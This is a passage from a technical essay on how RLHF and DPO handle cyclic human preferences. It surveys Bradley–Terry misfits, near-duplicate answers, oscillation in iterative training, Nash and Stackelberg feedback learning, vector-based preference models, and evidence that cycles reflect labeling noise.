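where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that go to that pair. The labelers supply $\ell$, but the developer's sampling supplies $\rho$. If exact scores exist, every squared term can reach zero and the weights don't matter. If they don't exist, the weights decide which pairs the scores get wrong.

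This can reverse the ranking that labelers would give after careful thought, as in the example of the labeler whose limited attention puts B ahead of A. That example assumed that the labeler compared every pair equally often. If the labeler instead compares A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the exact fit ranks A first, even though the labeler's judgment and the win rates are unchanged.

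When a win rate is near one half, more labels of the same kind can't show whether the answers are close in quality or the difference is large but hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds are the true gap multiplied by the labeler's attention, so log odds of 0.4 could mean a gap of 0.4 at full attention or a gap of 4 at a tenth of it. Low attention also makes labels much less informative. By Xing's lower bound, picking the better of two answers one point apart, with at most a 5 percent chance of error, takes at least 4 labels at full attention and at least 325 at a tenth of it.

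One line of statistical work handles cyclic data by estimating a ranking and a cyclic part together. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) takes this approach and states that fitting a purely transitive model to cyclic data distorts "both the recovered ranking and any inference drawn from it."

In the one real dataset that Xing tested for cycles, the distortion was small. The analysis kept 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, on 74 pairs among 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, weighted by the number of votes. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5 percent on average, and it reached 4.2 percent in fewer than one simulation in a hundred. After a correction for noise, the best single set of scores lost about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, out of a maximum of one bit.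 However, these votes compare whole models across many prompts and voters, so they may hide larger cycles among the answers to a single prompt, and pooling the voters may have created some of the cyclic part.

### Near-duplicate answers

A single score also misrepresents some labels that aren't cyclic. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Suppose a model has to guess a stranger's favorite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. If "feline" is added, cat lovers divide their choices between two words for the same animal, and "dog" still gets half. A model with equal scores for all three words predicts a third for each.

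The same assumption can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose 60 percent of people like one kind of answer and 40 percent like another, and labelers choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers get 30 percent of the choices each, and the less popular one gets 40 percent. Fitting scores to these choices puts the less popular answer $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, above each of the other two. If labelers instead see one answer of each kind, the popular one wins 60 percent of the time and gets the higher score.

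Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a reward model built on a small version of PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, and picked an answer written by GPT-4 about 70 percent of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test comparisons. They then trained it on sets of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, and its accuracy fell below 50 percent. The three GPT-4 answers had split the 70 percent, so each was picked about 23 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

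A model that already writes popular answers makes this worse, because it fills the sets with near-copies that compete with each other. Xu and colleagues derive how large a majority has to be for its preference to survive, under simplifying assumptions and with unlimited data. If the model writes the majority's kind of answer 80 percent of the time and labelers choose among four answers, training drives the model to the minority's kind unless the majority exceeds about 66 percent. With two answers per comparison, the threshold is 50 percent, so the majority always prevails. Ordinary RLHF and DPO train on pairs, so they avoid this particular failure.

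Comparing answers in pairs does not remove the influence of duplicates, however. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-copy of one answer can change the scores of the others substantially, even when labelers compare every pair equally often. This happens because the fitted scores depend on each answer's share of wins. In the balanced cycle, A, B and C tie. After an indistinguishable copy of C is added, A loses to two answers instead of one, and its share of wins falls from 50 to 44 percent. B beats both copies, so its share rises to 56 percent. The fit now ranks B first and A last, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The gap of 0.34 between their scores multiplies the policy's odds of B over A by about 29 when $\beta = 0.1$.

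If the labels had followed a single Bradley–Terry model, the copy would not have changed a fit with unlimited data, because the same scores would still reproduce every rate. Copies matter when preferences conflict in a way that scores cannot express. In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues had language models label answers to one prompt, with and without added near-copies, and trained a neural network on each dataset. The near-copies shifted the standard fit much more than a modified fit that gives less weight to answers resembling others.

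### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every labeler ranks one answer above another, the reward model does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking the model can express, the model reproduces that ranking.

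Ge and colleagues study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, as the last layer of a typical reward model does with the output of the layers below. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both axioms for these models, even when every labeler has a consistent ranking that such a model could express and every pair is compared equally often.

The example uses six answers, each described by two features. Three of them, a, b and c, lie far apart, and each has a near-copy, a′, b′ and c′. A majority of labelers ranks the a answers first, then the b answers, then the c answers. The minority has the opposite order. The majority and minority disagree about every pair except c and c′, where both rank c′ higher.

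The copy c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c and more of the second, by an even smaller amount. The many comparisons between distant answers push the weight on the first feature well above zero. With that weight, the decrease in the first feature lowers the reward for c′ more than the increase in the second raises it, so the reward model ranks c above c′ even though all the labelers prefer c′. This result requires disagreement about the other pairs. If everyone had submitted the same ranking, the model could have reproduced it and brought its loss as close to zero as desired.

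The violation of Pareto optimality also depends on the limited features. A model that can give any score to any answer ranks answers by their share of wins when all pairs are equally common. An answer that everyone prefers to another always has the larger share, so it ranks higher. Such a model can still go against majorities, as when it ranks B above A in Xing's example. Developers usually train the lower layers of a reward model along with the last one, which makes it more flexible than the models in the proof. The theorem doesn't establish how often real reward models go against a unanimous preference.

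### When consistent labels produce the same symptom

With DPO, the trained policy can change with the number of labels per pair even when the labels are consistent. Such a policy may look like one trained on contradictory preferences. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces this to the limits of the policy. The standard derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of each answer independently. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

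Their example has three answers with true scores of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely at first. Any change that makes A more likely than C also makes B less likely than C.

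If almost all the labels compare A with C, DPO raises $\theta$ to match A's advantage over C, which also lowers the probability of B, the best answer. With $\beta = 10$, the trained policy writes A 37 percent of the time, C 33 percent and B 30 percent. Training lowers the average true score of its answers from 2 to 1.97. If all three pairs were equally common, DPO would instead lower $\theta$ and make B the most likely answer.

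Too few labels also cause this sensitivity. In the analysis by Han and colleagues, the choice of pairs matters because a limited budget leaves some score differences poorly measured. More labels fix that problem, but they do not help when the policy cannot represent the scores or when preferences are cyclic.

If retraining on different pairs changes the ranking, there are therefore at least three possible explanations. Repeating the experiment with artificial labels drawn from a single set of scores would help separate them. If the ranking still changes, contradictions in the original labels cannot be the whole cause.

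### Repeated training rounds

The examples so far involve one round of training. Developers often repeat the process, using the new model to write answers for the next batch of comparisons, a practice called on-policy sampling. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what a cycle does to this loop. Their main results concern identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the policy to maximize its chance of beating a sampled rival, less the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. For one prompt with a fixed set of answers, a round changes the probability of answer $i$ from $\pi_t(i)$ to

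$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\;\exp\Big(\eta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the chance that labelers prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $\mu_t$ is the distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of those answers that comes from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The number $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference policy follows the latest model. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference is always the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the policy from the round before. Finally, $\eta$ is $1/\beta$, so a weak penalty means a large $\eta$ and a large step. (Chen and colleagues themselves write $\beta$ for this inverse.)

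The sum in the exponent is the average win rate of answer $i$ against the answers the policy currently gives. When most of those are A, C gains because it beats A. Once C is common, B gains, and then A gains again. The policy can repeat this cycle without ever settling.

Chen and colleagues prove when this happens for three answers, each of which beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. They take $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ to be even splits among the answers. A policy that starts close to the even split, but not on it, oscillates forever if

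$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\,\eta^2\,\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, $a$ is $1/6$. If $\beta = 0.1$ (so $\eta = 10$), all answers come from the current policy ($\lambda = 1$), and the reference follows that policy halfway ($\alpha = 0.5$), then the left side is $0.25 + 0.93 = 1.18$ and the policy oscillates. Near the even split, the policy's distance from that split grows by about 8 percent a round, and the policy completes a cycle in roughly six rounds. If half of the answers come from the fixed source, the left side drops to 0.48. The distance then shrinks by about 31 percent a round, and the policy returns to the even split.

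DPO is more prone to oscillate. The condition has the same form, but its second term is 16 times as large. This is because the log odds change four times as fast as the probability near an even split, and the condition squares that factor. In the same example, the policy settles only if less than about 22 percent of the answers come from the current model, so drawing half of them from a fixed source is no longer enough.

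At $\alpha = 1$, any on-policy sampling from cyclic preferences makes the even split unstable, however small the step. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO typically uses this setting, with each round's policy as the next round's reference, which also carries forward errors from noisy labels. The penalty still controls how fast the policy moves away from the even split. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same three labelers, the distance from the even split initially grows by about 7 percent a round at $\beta = 1$ and about fourfold at $\beta = 0.1$.

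Consistent preferences cause a different problem in the same loop, a loss of variety. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if they follow a ranking and, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. When the order is also strict and $\alpha = 1$, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top answer. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the policy can come very close to this but never reaches it. A loss of variety over repeated rounds is therefore not evidence that the labels are cyclic.

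### The HelpSteer simulation

Chen and colleagues tested whether the same behavior appears with less tidy preferences by using HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people score answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They selected four answers for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair among the four, they picked one of the five criteria at random and used the logistic formula to convert the difference in scores on that criterion into a win rate.

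This procedure produced 118 sets of win rates with a cycle and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. The researchers left out the remaining 2,455. They then applied the update rule to each set they kept for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities for the four answers.

In the cyclic sets, oscillation grew on average as $\alpha$ or the product $\eta\lambda$ increased. In one set, the policy settled when both were small and kept oscillating when either was larger. The sets differed widely, and the policy may need larger values in some than in others before it oscillates. In the strongly transitive sets, raising $\alpha$ or $\eta\lambda$ concentrated the policy on very few answers. Both results agree with the theory.

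The cycles came from the random choice of criterion for each pair. The scores on any one criterion put the answers in a consistent order, and no labeler reported preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The count of 118 therefore shows that cycles can arise when people judge different pairs by different standards, as some labelers may well do, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

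Chen and colleagues also did not train a language model in this test. They computed successive lists of four probabilities from known win rates, whereas a real model learns from a finite number of labels and shares its parameters across prompts. Those differences could dampen the oscillation or make it hard to distinguish from other changes.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports repeated DPO on a real language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but it studies personality traits rather than cyclic preferences. A trait could grow strongly when each round continued from the previous round's model, but the traits tested did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. This fits the prediction that anchoring to a fixed model limits feedback between rounds, but it does not show whether cyclic labels would make a language model oscillate.

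## The view that cycles are real preferences and training should represent them

A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without anyone having made a mistake. Some researchers therefore argue that giving each answer a single score discards true information about what people want. They train models that can represent cycles, but must then decide what a policy should produce when every answer loses to another.

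### Where real cycles could come from

Every verdict in Ana, Ben and Chloe's cycle correctly reports what two thirds of the group prefers, so careful relabeling would reproduce it.

Individuals can also produce cycles by weighing several qualities. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X beats Y on two of the three qualities, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. Seventeen students made all three of these majority choices themselves. Without their votes, the majorities would have ranked Y first, X second and Z third.

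The psychologist Amos Tversky found a related pattern in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered students pairs from a set of five gambles, which ran in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of winning 5 dollars to an 11-in-24 chance of winning 4 dollars. Students tended to take the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, which had nearly the same odds, but the better odds when comparing the two extremes, where the difference was easy to see. These choices form a cycle, because students preferred each gamble to the neighbor with the smaller prize but preferred the 4-dollar gamble to the 5-dollar one. Tversky had picked eight students out of 18 because a pretest suggested that they would choose this way, so the experiment does not show how common the pattern is.

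Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, questioned whether these students had cyclic preferences. Tversky showed each pair many times and looked for cycles among each student's majority choices. A student whose ranking changes between trials can produce such a cycle even if each ranking is consistent, just as Ana, Ben and Chloe do as a group.

Researchers can test this explanation. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of rankings the rates of those three choices cannot add up to more than 2. Rates of two thirds each reach that limit, while rates of 80 percent each add up to 2.4 and would rule the explanation out. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results fit a mixture of consistent rankings. A good fit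 does not prove consistency, because someone who follows a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each option in a pair 50 percent of the time and pass the test.

A reader whose ranking shifts with mood or context can produce the same labels as one whose preference is circular, so a reward model learns from the same data in either case. But what the developer should want from the model differs. The developer could try to find out which ranking applies if the reader's ranking shifts, but no such ranking exists if the preference itself is circular.

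### How likely a cycle is in a group

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how often majorities form cycles when every labeler is consistent. They assume at least three labelers, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all $n$ answers. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

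$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive numbers. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the list of answers grows.

Three labelers can rank three answers in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one group is cyclic is 44 percent. With 300 answers, it is 99.7 percent. The true chances are higher, because 30 answers contain 4,060 groups of three if the groups can overlap.

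If all rankings were equally likely, no answer would be better than any other on average, which is unrealistic. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight. A labeler picks a top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. A bound of the same form holds if all the weights lie between two fixed limits, but $c_1$ and $c_2$ now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

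Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks A above B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, where $\lambda$ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \log \lambda$. If the list of answers is fixed and their weights differ, the majorities come to match the order of the weights as the number of labelers grows, and the cycles disappear. For answers with scores 2, 1 and 0, three labelers produce a cycle about 1 percent of the time, and a very large group almost never does. The theorem therefore predicts cycles in small panels of labelers, but when the weights are unequal, it does not show that the wider population has cyclic preferences. By contrast, Ana, Ben and Chloe's cycle would persist in a million people split evenly among the three rankings.

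A reward model also fails by the theorem's standard if a list of 300 answers contains a single cyclic triple. No scores can match every majority in such a list, but some could match nearly all of them.

### Nash learning from human feedback

When no answer beats all the others, a developer needs another definition of the best policy. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one in Nash learning from human feedback, which sets up a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and a pairwise preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. The goal is a policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

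$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where changing either one alone would not make it win more often. Both sides have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in RLHF.

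For Ana, Ben and Chloe, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates against rivals that always write the same answer are

$$\text{against A: } \tfrac12 a + \tfrac13 b + \tfrac23 c, \qquad \text{against B: } \tfrac23 a + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac13 c, \qquad \text{against C: } \tfrac13 a + \tfrac23 b + \tfrac12 c.$$

The three rates always add up to 1.5, so if none is below one half, all of them must equal one half. The first equation then gives $b = c$ and the second gives $a = c$, so the policy must write each answer a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose to C two times in three.

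RLHF on balanced labels would leave the policy for this group unchanged. Nash learning moves the policy toward equal thirds, and a weaker penalty brings it closer.

A cycle does not always lead to a mixture. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium puts all its probability on one answer if and only if that answer is a Condorcet winner. In their example, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them 53, 52 and 51 percent of the time. The Nash policy therefore always outputs the fourth answer, despite the cycle among the other three.

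This limits how well the method preserves minority preferences, which Liu and colleagues claim as a benefit. In the same example, 49 percent of people prefer one of the other answers to the winner, but the policy never produces that answer. The policy varies its answers when there is no overall winner, regardless of the size of the minorities. Their proof that winners become rare in long lists again assumes a fixed number of labelers and weights within fixed limits.

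### Letting one policy answer another

Pásztor and colleagues propose a turn-based game called Stackelberg learning from human feedback. One policy, the leader, writes an answer. A second policy, the follower, sees the prompt and that answer, then writes another answer that people should prefer to the first. Training rewards the leader for answers that compare well even with the follower's best answer. A single language model can play both roles, with the request "Improve the previous answer!" in the follower's prompt.

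In the balanced cycle, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader may write any of the three, since each loses to its best reply two times in three.

The solutions differ more clearly in an uneven group. Suppose again that 20 percent of labelers share Ana's ranking, 45 percent share Ben's and 35 percent share Chloe's. Against its strongest rival, A loses 80 percent of the time, C loses 65 percent and B loses 55 percent, so the leader always writes B. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the methods produce these answers:

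| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, with all pairs compared equally often | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Stackelberg leader | 0% | 100% | 0% |

RLHF picks C because it has the highest share of wins, 57.5 percent compared with 55 percent for B. Nash learning produces C least often. It produces A three times as often, even though A has by far the lowest share of wins, because A is the only answer that beats B. Its mixture also doesn't match the share of people who like each answer best, which would be a third way to respect the same preferences. The three approaches lead to very different policies, and the labels alone don't determine which to choose.

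The follower is most useful to someone who can ask for another answer. In the balanced group, a user with Ana's ranking would like to see A. A Nash policy that samples independently shows A within two attempts 56 percent of the time and within three 70 percent of the time. The follower moves around the cycle, so it shows A within two attempts 67 percent of the time and always within three.

### Answers as vectors

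Both games need a model of pairwise preferences. Pairwise judges are one option, but they can show position bias and have to read every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call the general preference model. It reads one answer at a time, like a score-based reward model, but outputs several numbers instead of one. These numbers form a vector. In the smallest version, answer A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$, answer B has $(b_1, b_2)$, and the score for A over B is

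$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

The logistic function turns this score into a win rate, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the answers changes the sign of the score but not its size, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of the answers does not affect either one's predicted win rate. If every vector has 1 as its second number, the formula becomes $a_1 - b_1$, the difference between two scores, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

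A cycle appears when the vectors point in different directions around a circle. Take three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\,0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

Then

$$\begin{aligned}
s(A,B) &= 1 \times 0.866 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.866,\\
s(B,C) &= (-0.5)(-0.866) - (0.866)(-0.5) = 0.866,\\
s(C,A) &= (-0.5)(0) - (-0.866)(1) = 0.866.
\end{aligned}$$

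Each answer beats the next about 70 percent of the time. For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second, measured counterclockwise. An answer therefore beats every rival less than half a turn ahead of it. The model also learns a multiplier for each prompt, and a multiplier of 0.8 would lower the 70 percent rate to Ana, Ben and Chloe's two thirds.

Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds up the pairs' scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a long enough vector for each answer, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences among a finite set of answers.

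With only two numbers per answer, the model cannot place a clear winner above a cycle. The winner would need all its rivals within half a turn ahead of it, but the answers in a cycle spread around the whole circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* solves this by adding an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$s(A,B) = \underbrace{r(A) - r(B)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

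The paper calls this the hybrid reward-cyclic model. If the vectors have length 1, the cyclic part never exceeds 1 in size, so an answer whose ordinary score is more than 1 above the others beats them all, whatever cycle they form. A general preference model with four numbers per answer can also represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. The paper argues that no fixed count of numbers per answer is enough for every cycle, but its proof keeps the cycle's vectors constant, and training can change them.

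### How the cyclic test sets were made

To test the general preference model, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt where A scored higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a suitable criterion. They recorded the three results as plain preferences, which gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples.

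Zhang and colleagues trained general preference models and Bradley–Terry models, starting from Google's small language model Gemma-2B-it, for 50 passes through the data. The general preference models got 100 percent of the test comparisons right, and the Bradley–Terry models got between 50 and 62.9 percent. A score-based model like Bradley–Terry ranks the answers, so on complete cycles of three it can get at most two of the three labels right, or 67 percent. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results came fairly close to that limit, though Zhang and colleagues compare the models' performance to random guessing.

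*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* extends the test with a fourth answer that beats the other three on all the selected criteria. The models first learned the three comparisons with the winner, which raised accuracy from 50 to 75 percent, and then learned the cycle. The exception was a general preference model with two numbers per answer, which never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner than a general preference model with four numbers per answer and ended with higher accuracy.

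These experiments confirm that the models can express cycles, but not that people have cyclic preferences. The researchers created each cycle by switching the criterion between pairs. If the labels had been written as "A is more honest than B" and "B is more helpful than C", they would not have contradicted each other. The tests also reused the training examples in different comparison pairs, so they provide little evidence about how the models handle new prompts. A model flexible enough to learn these cycles could equally well learn a cycle caused by a misclick.

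Zhang and colleagues reply that cycles can occur without a change of criterion, and they give examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the prompt asks for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. Answer A confuses the center with other institutions, B gets important facts wrong, and C thoroughly describes a different museum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that evaluators might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for discussing the right institution, and C to A for thoroughness. The question stays the same in this example, but the reason for each preference changes, and they attribute the preferences to different evaluators. C scores higher than B on three of the four criteria in UltraFeedback's own ratings.

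A stronger argument for these methods is that they can predict the next label better than a ranking can. When labelers judge different pairs by different standards, as Chen and colleagues simulated, the labels can form cycles that a ranking cannot reproduce. The methods still do not recover the labelers' reasons, which a developer could collect by asking labelers to judge each quality separately.

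Both papers cite Tversky's experiment as evidence that human preferences can be cyclic, and neither cites the reply by Regenwetter and colleagues.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

If cycles are common and important, models that represent them should also do better on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues report such a gain on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers. With Gemma-2B-it, the general preference model scored 82.3 percent and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6.

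Most of the larger gain disappeared when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison. Its Gemma-based Bradley–Terry model reached 79.8 percent, and the general preference model's advantage shrank to 1.2 points. With Llama, the advantage was 0.7 points. The paper also tested all three kinds of model on the newer RewardBench 2. The table gives the score of the best version of each, in percent.

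| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid reward-cyclic model | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The hybrid model's gains of about one point may not come from cycles. Its vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In the trained Gemma model, the average was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, which is far from zero for vectors of length 1, so the part meant for cycles also helped to rank the answers.

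Results for policies trained with these models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with the two kinds of preference model in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The general preference model gave a higher win rate in all 12, but its policies also wrote longer answers, which AI judges tend to favor. After a correction for length, it gave a lower rate in 10 of the 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture the value of thorough answers. In a further test that adjusted the training for length, the corrected rates were nearly equal, at 45.55 and 45.51 percent.

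The hybrid model had a higher length-corrected win rate than Bradley–Terry. With preference models based on Gemma, the rates were 43.0 and 40.1 percent. With preference models based on Llama, the two were almost level, at 40.62 and 40.56 percent. The best results, 44.8 percent with Gemma and 41.9 percent with Llama, came from a schedule that changes the weights of the hybrid model's two parts over three training rounds. The cyclic part's weight rises from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42, while the transitive part's weight stays above 1.5. Reversing the schedule, so that training emphasized cycles first, lowered the Llama result to 38.7 percent. The evidence for representing cycles thus comes from a method that works best when cycles have less weight than transitive preferences.

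Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain. Their policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward. They treat each pair of numbers in the vectors as a separate aspect of quality, put the aspects on the same scale, and adjust the training if one starts to dominate. This prevents the policy from improving one aspect, such as length, at the expense of the rest.

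This result is not evidence that cycles are the cause. The method gives each sampled answer its average score against the other samples. In the 120-degree example, each answer beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount, so all three averages are zero and the cycle doesn't affect that training step. The cycle has an effect only if the samples are uneven.

Pásztor and colleagues tested their leader and follower on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings on five qualities, using a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Judged by the preference model that had supplied the training signal, the leader's answers beat those of an RLHF policy 61 percent of the time and tied with those of a Nash policy. The follower's answers beat the leader's 60.5 percent of the time. Because the same model was used for training and judging, these figures show that training met its objective but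 not that people would prefer the same answers.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with feedback from a larger AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 for the leader and 44.6 for the follower. A DPO version of the same starting model reached 33.4, but it had learned from different answers and feedback. On a test of following exact instructions, the DPO model scored 75.2 percent, the leader 71.7, and the follower 61.9. The follower also sees a first draft, which could help whether or not preferences are cyclic.

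### Whether a policy that randomizes is inconsistent

A Nash policy for the balanced cycle may answer the same question differently each time, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where users need consistency and reliability. This variation is a different fault from a cycle, because a policy's probabilities cannot form one. The pairwise preference model behind the policy does contain the cycle, as researchers designed it to, so only the preference model has inherited the cycle in the strict sense of "inherit".

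Liu and colleagues argue that when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact, always giving the same answer suppresses minority views. For a factual question, if most people recognize the correct answer, it would beat every alternative, so the Nash policy would not randomize. Choosing among the three answers with equal probability gives Ana, Ben and Chloe each their favorite a third of the time. That is fairer than always writing A, but it does not raise the average number of people who get their favorite. If the developer knew who was asking, the policy could give each person the answer they prefer.

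The game-theoretic argument is also weaker when models aren't competing. Randomizing protects a policy from a rival that could otherwise predict its answer and produce one people prefer. A user who sees only one answer can't choose a rival's, so this protection matters more to a developer whose model competes in side-by-side votes, as on Chatbot Arena.

Training may not produce the balanced mixture. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training method approaches the equilibrium over many rounds, but only for the average of the policies from all rounds. Their update has the same form as one that Chen and colleagues showed can circle forever when each round starts from the previous policy. A developer who keeps only the final policy could therefore get one that almost always writes A because A was ahead when training stopped.

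## The view that cycles are labelling errors, and how often they occur

If most cycles are labelling errors, developers should find and correct the labels behind them instead of building models that reproduce the cycles. The argument that they are errors rests on evidence that many labels don't measure a stable preference.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, add that survey results shift sharply when people can choose "I don't know". A labeler who must pick one of two answers doesn't have that option and may pick at random when they have no preference. Random picks between each pair of three answers form a cycle a quarter of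 the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better, and unstable when the task calls for a value judgment, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

### Conflicting ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

To measure instability, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for annotators who had rated similar items differently. In PRISM, people rate models' answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to score how close any two prompts were in meaning, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a conflict whenever one annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

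The median annotator had conflicts on 56.4 percent of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms. When all annotators were pooled, the PRISM rate was only 20 percent (136 conflicts among 683 pairs). In an appendix, the rate is 55 percent across 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

Some of these conflicts are reasonable differences. The PRISM search matched prompts but not answers, so in 71 of the 136 conflicts the annotator rated two different answers, which may have deserved different scores. The other 65 involved identical answers. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and another asks which personal details it records. Annotators rated the second 23 points more harmful on average. The researchers classified about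 106 of the 240 PluriHarms conflicts as differences in the direction they expected.

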